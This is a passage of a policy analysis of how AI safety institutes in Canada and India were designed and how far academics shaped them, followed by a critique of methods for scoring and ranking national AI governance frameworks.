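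UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, has a standard method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) used it to prepare a national policy report and held five consultations around the country, according to IndiaAI's *MeitY, UNESCO hold stakeholder consultation on AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*. Officials who use the method answer the questions its designers thought important, so the designers have some influence even if they recommend nothing. Academics can have the same effect. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reported that the International AI Safety Report guided the choice of the first topics for the Canadian institute's research programme.

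The UK institute's Alignment Project is an example of joint funding. The Government of Canada (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would help fund the project's research on making AI systems act as humans intend. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* puts the contribution at C$1 million, about 3 percent of what was then a C$29 million initiative. The money goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Yoshua Bengio joined the project's advisory board.

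Such a small share is unlikely to give Canada much control over the programme. In a grant programme, the institute also influences the universities, because academics who want the money have a reason to study what the institute wants to know.

Singapore put its whole institute in a university, while India planned to spread its institute across many organisations, each hosting a small unit.

Amlan Mohanty's career shows how people carry ideas into government. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), written at the think tank Carnegie India, compared the British, American, EU and Singaporean bodies and urged India to discuss creating its own. A year later Mohanty was a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and a member of the committee that drafted the country's AI guidelines. The chairman was Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the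 Indian Institute of Technology Madras (SCC Online, *MeitY launches India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission*, 2025). The committee was told to study the available literature and developments in other countries, among other tasks, so it had good reason to want someone who had already compared safety institutes.

### Canada: an academic programme beside government projects

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada leads the country's AI safety institute, which has two research streams. In the first, the institute funds Canadian and foreign experts through CIFAR to study questions they propose themselves. In the second, the National Research Council, a government research agency, carries out projects that the government directs. The ministry includes joint testing with other countries and guidance for developers and the public in this second stream.

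The government pays for both. It gave CIFAR C$27 million, just over half of the C$50 million originally budgeted for the institute, to run what *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) calls an independent programme. In 2025, CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million of its money, or 9 percent, to 12 projects involving more than 55 experts. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers. If those ten are among the 12 projects, the other two shared about C$1.4 million.

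Academics largely decide what this programme studies. Its co-directors are Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. A research council guides the work, and its members come from CIFAR, the National Research Council, universities and the country's three national AI institutes. The projects include a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, safeguards for users of companion chatbots, and a study of the reliability of 11 leading models. Several of these subjects differ greatly from the cyber and biological risks that the British institute mainly tests for.

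The academics' role in everything else is only advisory. The institute's job is to fund research and inform policy, and it has no regulatory authority. When it opened in November 2024, a senior official told The Logic that the government was still deciding which risks the institute would check for and whether it would try to test systems before release. The ministry would make those decisions, though a university researcher could influence them by publishing a good study.

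The programme also has a problem common in small fields, because the people best qualified to choose projects often work at the institutions that run them. Régis is affiliated with Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, and Papernot with the Vector Institute in Toronto. Mila runs the chatbot project, and Vector did the study of 11 models. Nothing suggests that the selection was unfair, but outsiders would trust it more easily if CIFAR published who had stepped aside from which decisions.

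### India: an institute made of partners

India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme the cabinet had approved in March 2024. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which research institutions and companies join a central hub and take on projects.

In May 2025, IndiaAI, which runs the mission, invited universities, companies, start-ups and government agencies to apply as partners on the same terms. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" and receive a grant. Applicants would say what kinds of work they could support. The institute would divide the work among the cells, partly by expertise, and could change a partner's tasks as needs changed.

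Indian academics would be more closely tied to their institute than Canadian ones, but would have less control over what they study. Canadian researchers propose questions, and a council made up largely of other researchers guides the choice, while an Indian cell carries out a technical task assigned by the hub. The Indian arrangement may produce more useful results for officials, who can ask for a tool they need instead of hoping someone proposes it, but it also makes it easier for them to avoid awkward subjects.

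The mission has also funded separate research projects, which leave academics more freedom. It asked for proposals on set themes, such as removing bias or making a model forget part of its training data. By December 2024 it had chosen eight projects, seven of them from teams that included a university or technical institute. The following October, the Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that the mission had chosen five more from over 400 proposals, with technical advice from a committee of experts from different sectors.

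Academics have only an advisory role under India's rules. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) say that the institute should provide technical expertise "while sector regulators continue to exercise enforcement powers". A separate expert committee gives the government technical and strategic advice. Ravindran and the director of IIT Gandhinagar sit on it, but so do three industry associations, and MeitY's most senior civil servant chairs it, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

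It is unclear how much of India's AI Safety Institute exists. IndiaAI's call for partners and the 2025 guidelines both describe it as established. But in July 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, a minister told parliament that it "is being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). That October, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), still called for one.

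| Programme | Who pays | What academics decide | What they only advise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, research through CIFAR | Federal government | Most of the research questions | Policy, and what the government tests |
| Canada, government-directed projects | Federal government | Little | The government's priorities |
| India, partner cells | IndiaAI Mission | What work to offer | Which work the hub assigns, and any rules that follow |
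| UK Alignment Project | UK, Canada and other partners | What to propose | The programme's direction, through its advisory board |

### The proposal for an African institute

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI safety institute for the whole of Africa. They found that no African country had a dedicated safety institute, and that only 26.8 percent of the states measured had taken concrete steps on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Their plan also calls for policy that prioritizes the rights of the most vulnerable people, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual forum at the African Union level.

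Cost is a good argument for African countries to share one institute. Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues note that this makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. Separate national institutes would each face that shortage. A shared institute could also test models in languages spoken in several countries.

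However, a continental institute would be even further from enforcement than most national institutes. It would have to get its findings to regulators in more than 50 countries, many of which have no law that lets regulators act on them. The plan would work better if each government named an office to receive the findings and decided in advance what that office could do with them.

The proposal is the product of an international partnership. Most of its 25 authors work at African institutions, but others are at Oxford, Cambridge, the University of Luxembourg and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The group was not the first to suggest something similar. It cites a 2024 article by Rumman Chowdhury that called for an AI safety institute in Africa, and a May 2025 proposal by Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo for a regional taskforce. Wiaterek and Abungu then helped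 write the new plan.

If the African Union created an institute, its existence alone would be weak evidence of whose proposal had led to it. A commitment to testing in 25 African languages would be better evidence because it is specific.

### A test for influence, applied to India

A convincing case that researchers influenced an institution must meet four conditions. The researchers made their proposal before the government decided, and the institution matches that proposal in wording or structure. Specific researchers and officials are known to have been in contact, and the match has no simpler explanation.

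India's hub-and-spoke design is a good case to test, because a think-tank researcher proposed it in print three months before the government announced it. Sahiba (2024), in *India’s AI Safety Institute*, was writing as a programme manager at The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. These are the main events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 2024 | Mohanty and Bharadwaj call for a "strategic dialogue" on an Indian institute |
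| About 2 October 2024 | The government launches quantum technology hubs on a "Hub-Spoke-Spike" model |
| 7 October 2024 | MeitY consults companies, universities and other groups about the institute |
| 22 October 2024 | Sahiba recommends a hub-and-spoke model |
| January 2025 | The government announces a hub-and-spoke institute |

Sahiba's proposal passes on timing and partly on structure. She wanted a central hub to coordinate the work, with spokes that included universities, start-ups, large companies, civil society and government bodies. The announced institute has a hub, and universities and companies can be spokes. But she saw the spokes as representing different groups in society, who would help develop and spread good practice, while the government's spokes are mainly research contractors.

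OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* also lists "Dialogue" among the organisations that received MeitY's questions before the October meeting, along with several IITs, Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. In one question, reproduced in the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), the ministry asked what organisational structure would suit the institute best. MeitY's December 2024 answer to a parliamentary question confirms that the consultation covered the institute's "operational model".

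However, Sahiba published her article 15 days after the meeting. The Dialogue may have suggested the model to officials there, officials may have suggested it to The Dialogue, or another participant may have raised it with both. A list of those invited cannot show which of these happened, though minutes of the meeting might.

The claim fails on the last requirement because there are two simpler explanations. First, India's government had just used a similar structure for quantum research. The Department of Science and Technology's *NQM Landmark* describes central hubs, projects called spokes and individual research groups called spikes. The Quantum Insider's *India's National Quantum Mission Launches Four Thematic Hubs* (2024) dates the launch to before the MeitY meeting. Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, spoke about the quantum hubs when they were announced, and his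 office later published the description of the AI institute. Second, the IndiaAI Mission was already paying universities for AI safety projects, so calling them spokes required little new thinking.

The record therefore shows only a correlation between Sahiba's article and the institute's design. She may have strengthened an idea that officials already favoured, but they could easily have reached the same design without her.

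The same is true of Mohanty and Bharadwaj's essay. They asked for a dialogue, and MeitY held one about three months later, but MeitY already had a reason to hold one because of the Seoul summit and the example of other governments. The essay did not propose a hub-and-spoke model. Mohanty's place on the drafting committee cannot explain the institute's creation either, because MeitY formed the committee six months after announcing the institute.

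The 2025 guidelines are a much clearer example of borrowing, because they acknowledge their source and nobody has to infer influence from dates. They state that their seven principles were adapted from a report published that August by a committee set up by India's central bank. But here one Indian committee borrowed from another, and researchers abroad had no visible part in it.

### What else could explain the designs

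So many countries have an institute probably because governments copy one another, which seems to be the best explanation. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, first showed interest in one at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the UK and the US announced theirs. Canada's April 2024 budget then included funding for it. Mohanty and Bharadwaj called this spread of institutes the "Bletchley effect".

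*What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, compared the British, American and EU bodies. It came out after the budget, too late to have prompted the decision to create Canada's institute. Its boldest suggestion was to explore a power to block unsafe systems before release, or to compel companies to give access to their models. Canada's institute got neither power. A law student wrote the paper while working as a summer research assistant, so it is weak evidence about what senior academics could achieve, but it does show that publishing a comparison before an institute opens is not enough to shape it.

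Company preferences could help explain why the institutes lack power. Large American developers were at MeitY's consultation, and Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected the private sector to support an Indian institute because it could "help counteract burdensome regulation". Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a discussion in which more than 20 people from industry, government, universities and other groups agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers. Several favoured a hub-and-spoke structure, but the account does not date the discussion and appeared after the announcement, so it cannot show where the structure came from.

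Companies would have wanted the institute to have a limited role, but that does not prove they caused it. India already preferred to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators, and its ministry might have made the same choice without companies' involvement.

Domestic bureaucracy seems to best explain how the work is organised. CIFAR was already running Canada's national AI strategy, so the government, like Singapore's, could give the new work to an existing organisation. In Canada and India, then, academics had more visible influence over what to research than over whether to create an institute or what powers to give it.

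### Risks of academic influence

Some academics and research organisations take money from companies whose products a safety institute may test. CIFAR's supporters include corporations and governments, although the C$27 million for its safety programme is public money. Companies can also take part directly. One of the seven drafters of India's guidelines was a senior researcher at Microsoft. Companies can also become partners in the Indian institute, so they may help to write tests for their own products, as in Singapore.

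Advisers can have commercial ties without working for a developer. Ikigai Law, which hosted the discussion of the Indian institute, advises technology companies and was MeitY's partner for the UNESCO consultations. These ties don't make its account wrong, but they are relevant when it reports a consensus against regulatory powers.

Advice can also draw on too few countries. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, Sahiba and the Toronto comparison all relied mainly on the same few institutes, because those were the ones with work to describe in 2024. A ministry that read all three could mistake this overlap for independent support for the British or American model. Some participants in Ikigai Law's discussion warned against adopting Western approaches without adapting them to India.

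International negotiations can have the same gap. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. None was in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

A borrowed design may also be wrong for the country that adopts it. A poorer country that copied the institutes testing frontier models might spend its whole budget repeating tests others had already done. India's design avoids some of the cost by using existing university laboratories, but it needs a hub strong enough to coordinate them.

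The Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian charity that works with poor communities, wanted civil society groups to have at least 20 percent of the seats in India's institute. IndiaAI set no such quota in its call for partners. It asked applicants to show technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure, which universities and technology companies can do much more easily than groups representing people harmed by AI systems.

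## How national frameworks are scored and compared

Officials who want to adopt another country's framework need a way to judge whether it is better than their own. Several research groups publish comparisons of national frameworks, some with scores. A country's standing depends heavily on what the researchers count, so the UK can rank near the top in one comparison and near the bottom in another.

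### Four choices behind a comparison

Researchers have to choose a unit of comparison. If they compare general AI laws, the UK has none to include. They can instead compare portfolios, meaning all the official documents through which a government steers AI. Prabhakar and colleagues list five British documents in their overview, including a 2023 white paper and a standard that requires central government to publish records of algorithms it uses in decisions affecting the public. They leave out the Online Safety Act, one of the two binding British statutes in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues. That mapping counts individual provisions, and the UK has one of the largest collections by that count.

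The criteria matter just as much. In Schwab and colleagues' study, one of the British entries under incident reporting is an AI Security Institute template that calls for companies to have reporting procedures but doesn't call for them to report anything. The UK would therefore qualify if the criterion were whether a country addresses incident reporting, but not if it were whether companies have a duty to report.

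Researchers also need to decide how to score rules they cannot find. Suppose a criterion has four parts, and a country scores 4, 4 and 2 out of 5 on three of them. If the researchers treat the fourth as absent and score it 1, the average is 2.75. If they leave it out because their search was inconclusive, the average is 3.33. This choice can greatly change the score of a government that publishes little, or publishes in a language the researchers read poorly.

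A comparison needs a cutoff date, because without one researchers may credit a country with rules that were never in force at the same time. A cutoff at the end of 2025 would have excluded the other binding statute, the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

The table shows the UK's standing on four questions. The first result comes from a readiness index and the others from the mapping of twenty jurisdictions.

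| Question | UK result |
|---|---|
| How well placed is the government to use AI for the public's benefit? | 2nd of 195 countries |
| How many provisions on general-purpose AI does it have? | 44, one fewer than Australia, which has the most outside the EU |
| How many of them are binding? | 12, behind only the EU and Brazil |
| How many of the binding ones place a duty on model providers? | None |

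All four results are accurate, but only the last shows whether the law requires a developer to do anything about a dangerous model.

### The eight-jurisdiction framework

Prabhakar and colleagues tried to make these choices explicit in a scoring framework for China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, with the EU as a supranational comparator. They chose these eight for their differences in technical capacity and style of government, so the set does not represent governments in general.

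The framework has 25 criteria in five categories:

- **Risk governance and safety:** safety standards, audits and red-teaming, human oversight, containment, and long-term resilience.
- **Effectiveness and feasibility:** the capacity of institutions, clarity, enforceability, measurability, resources and incentives.
- **Scope:** the stages of an AI system's life, the range of risks, who takes part, adaptability, and fit with international rules.
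- **Rights:** fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability.
- **Social and economic effects:** public benefit, innovation, growth, equity and trust.

Each criterion has one or more sub-criteria, which evaluators score from 1 to 5. Before scoring, they fix the cutoff date and list every document in the portfolio with its legal status. They then search the documents for evidence on each sub-criterion and choose the highest written description, or "anchor", that the evidence fully supports. In general, 1 means a defined search found nothing, 2 a vague mention, 3 a partial provision, 4 a clear one and 5 a detailed one. Evaluators must cite the provision behind every score. If they cannot determine from the search whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and report how much of the framework they could score.

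This procedure makes it harder to cheat, even unconsciously. An evaluator cannot add a favourable document after seeing a weak result, and a critic can look up the cited provision and disagree. Prabhakar and colleagues also want at least two people to score each portfolio separately and to publish how far they agreed before discussing their differences.

Nobody has yet published a full set of scores. Prabhakar and colleagues present the method with one short example and say the next step is to apply it to complete portfolios.

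### One score worked through

The example is sub-criterion 8.4, on legal status and force. Its anchors, slightly shortened, are these:

| Score | Legal status | Example from Prabhakar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A strategy or white paper with no legal obligations | |
| 2 | Voluntary guidelines or a code of conduct | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework |
| 3 | Binding only in a narrow area, such as government purchasing | |
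| 4 | A binding regulation or executive order with legal consequences | |
| 5 | A broad statute with strong enforcement powers and penalties | EU AI Act; South Korea's AI Basic Act |

Singapore's score of 2 applies only to the named framework. Singapore also has a binding data protection law, so an evaluator who considered all its measures might score it higher.

Prabhakar and colleagues do not score the UK on this point, but under their anchors its score would depend heavily on which document was assessed. The 2023 white paper would get a 1. The algorithm standard, which is mandatory for central government, fits the description of a 3. The Online Safety Act would probably get at least a 4 because it is a binding statute with penalties, although it doesn't regulate developers of general-purpose models as such.

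Legal force also has little effect on the overall score. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total, and the criteria within a category share its weight equally, as do the sub-criteria within a criterion. Effectiveness and feasibility has six criteria, and enforceability has four sub-criteria, so the weight of legal status is

1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120

The three-point gap between the EU and Singapore changes the total by only 0.025 on a five-point scale. Clarity has a single sub-criterion, whether the policy has an implementation plan, so having a plan counts four times as much as being law. Binding rules can also earn points under compliance monitoring, penalties and incentives, which reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. Researchers may set other weights if they declare them before scoring and also report the result under the default weights.

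Averaging is also difficult because the anchors are in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Moving from no rule to a vague mention may achieve almost nothing, while moving from guidance to an enforceable duty may change how a whole industry behaves. An average counts each step as one point. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may differ and advise readers to start with the category results instead of the total.

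The framework also has a gap in scoring whether countries act on known risks. Prabhakar and colleagues write that assessing audits and red-teaming should include checking whether a bad result leads to a remedy, but none of the four sub-criteria under that heading scores this separately. They cover independent audits, misuse, red-teaming requirements and outside scrutiny, so a country could do well on all four even if its testers had nobody to report to. A sub-criterion on who must respond to a finding, and how soon, would be useful.

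Even if applied perfectly, the framework would measure only written policy. An evaluator can confirm from a law's text that it provides for fines, but not whether anyone has paid one. The evaluator may also underrate an office that works well without published procedures.

### What a readiness index rewards

Readiness indices cover far more countries and have a different purpose. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess how far each of 195 governments can "harness AI to benefit the public". Earlier editions assessed only how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition was the newest on the Oxford Insights website in late October 2026.

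The index has 69 indicators grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The governance pillar is the main one that assesses rules, and a country can meet similar aims through guidance instead of law. Much of the rest of the index covers computing power, data, skills and the local AI industry. The United States came first with 87.20 points out of 100, compared with 77.64 for the UK, according to the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. Iida and colleagues attribute the American lead to its companies, research institutions and computing power, but these strengths don't show that the government can control the risks of AI.

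The index also gives credit for plans. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness as Governments Move* reports that India reached 27th place partly through new guidelines, a planned governance group and nearly $1.3 billion for AI infrastructure over five years. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that the UK, Egypt, Serbia and Australia all scored 100 on policy capacity, although Egypt ranked only 51st overall. Clear plans and funding are useful, but full marks for such different governments are weak evidence of how well they carry out their policies.

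ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, published early that year, suggests how wide the gap between plans and practice can be. France came third for readiness but last in this index of how public servants use AI, and nearly half of its public servants had never used the technology at work, Min (2026) reported for Euronews. The UK and Germany also struggled to turn their ambitions into practical tools. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the study, so its assumption that more use is better deserves some caution. But it is hard to dispute the study's central point that what governments write in strategies "does not automatically translate into real-world impact" (ITIF, 2026).

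Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to policy. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) lists China sixth in the readiness index. A revised index the next month placed it eighth, up from 23rd in the 2024 edition, but the index's question and method had changed between editions. Iida and colleagues believe even eighth is too low, because outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI. Prabhakar and colleagues' "not scorable" category would at least show that uncertainty.

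A readiness index is a reasonable guide for a government deciding where to invest in skills or computing power, but a poor one for deciding what powers to give its safety institute.

### When guidance works like law

The hardest problem in comparing frameworks is that a document's legal form can differ from its force in practice. Schwab and colleagues found such differences in three countries.

None of Japan's 25 provisions in the dataset is binding. One expert said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. The government issued the policy as guidance and did not name its target, but everyone concerned understood who was meant. Companies comply to keep winning government contracts and stay in supply chains, so the pressure is commercial and administrative.

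The central bank of the United Arab Emirates published a guidance note in 2026 for the financial institutions it licenses. Schwab and colleagues classed the note as soft law, but an expert review found that it works as hard law, because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. Under Prabhakar and colleagues' anchors, the note would probably score 2 for legal force, the same as a voluntary framework that companies can ignore without penalty.

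An interviewee in Chile described the national consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, which industry at first resisted. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

The evidence for all three cases is thin. Schwab and colleagues interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and asked experts on the other seventeen jurisdictions to check written reports. The interviewees spoke on condition that their comments not be attributed to them by name, so readers cannot judge their experience or interests. The researchers consulted the experts to verify the mapping, and did not survey companies or measure compliance.

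The three claims differ in strength. The Emirati claim rests on a known power, since a central bank that grants licences can usually withdraw them. Records of actual penalties would make it more convincing. Anyone could check the change described in the Chilean claim by visiting a sample of websites, but it is harder to show that the recommendation caused it, since companies may have bought chatbots that already identified themselves for customers elsewhere. The Japanese claim is the broadest and the hardest to test, because it concerns how a whole business culture responds to officials.

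Together, the cases are good evidence that researchers should not infer how much a framework affects behavior from whether it is law or guidance. They do not show how often guidance works, and Canada's voluntary code suggests that it can fail, since major developers have not signed it.

Schwab and colleagues partly allow for this by classifying 55 recommendations as enforceable because of the powers of the bodies that issued them. But a regulator may never use its powers, and a ministry without formal powers may secure compliance through purchasing. A better comparison would record legal form and observed compliance separately, and leave compliance blank where nobody has checked it.

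### Whether a design reduces harm

None of these comparisons measures whether one design prevents more harm than another. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that later studies compare their scores with enforcement actions, compliance records, incidents, budgets and public complaints. Researchers would need these data over several years and a way to separate the effect of a policy from the effects of other changes.

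Incident counts can be a misleading way to compare national frameworks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but more people used AI in 2025, and journalists may have paid more attention to its failures. A country that introduces a strict reporting duty will probably record more incidents at first, even if the law is working.

Serious incidents are also too rare for simple statistics. Suppose a country averages two a year, and a new law halves that number. Researchers would need about 23 years of records from before the law and another 23 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. The models and the law would both have changed many times by then.

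Comparing countries can miss a framework's effect, because developers sell the same models in many of them. If an EU order led a company to fix a model everywhere, incidents might fall as much in Britain as in France. A study comparing the two countries would then find no difference, even though the order had worked.

Researchers could learn more, and sooner, by tracking what happens to individual findings. For each serious problem an institute discovers, they would need to know when the institute told the developer or a regulator, what the recipient did, how many days that took, and whether a second test confirmed the fix. They would also need the cases in which nobody acted. Institutes could publish these figures as yearly totals without describing the flaws, and a regulator could do the same for the incident reports it receives. The figures would show how often findings reached someone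 able to act on them in time, although a fast response would not prove that it had prevented a disaster.
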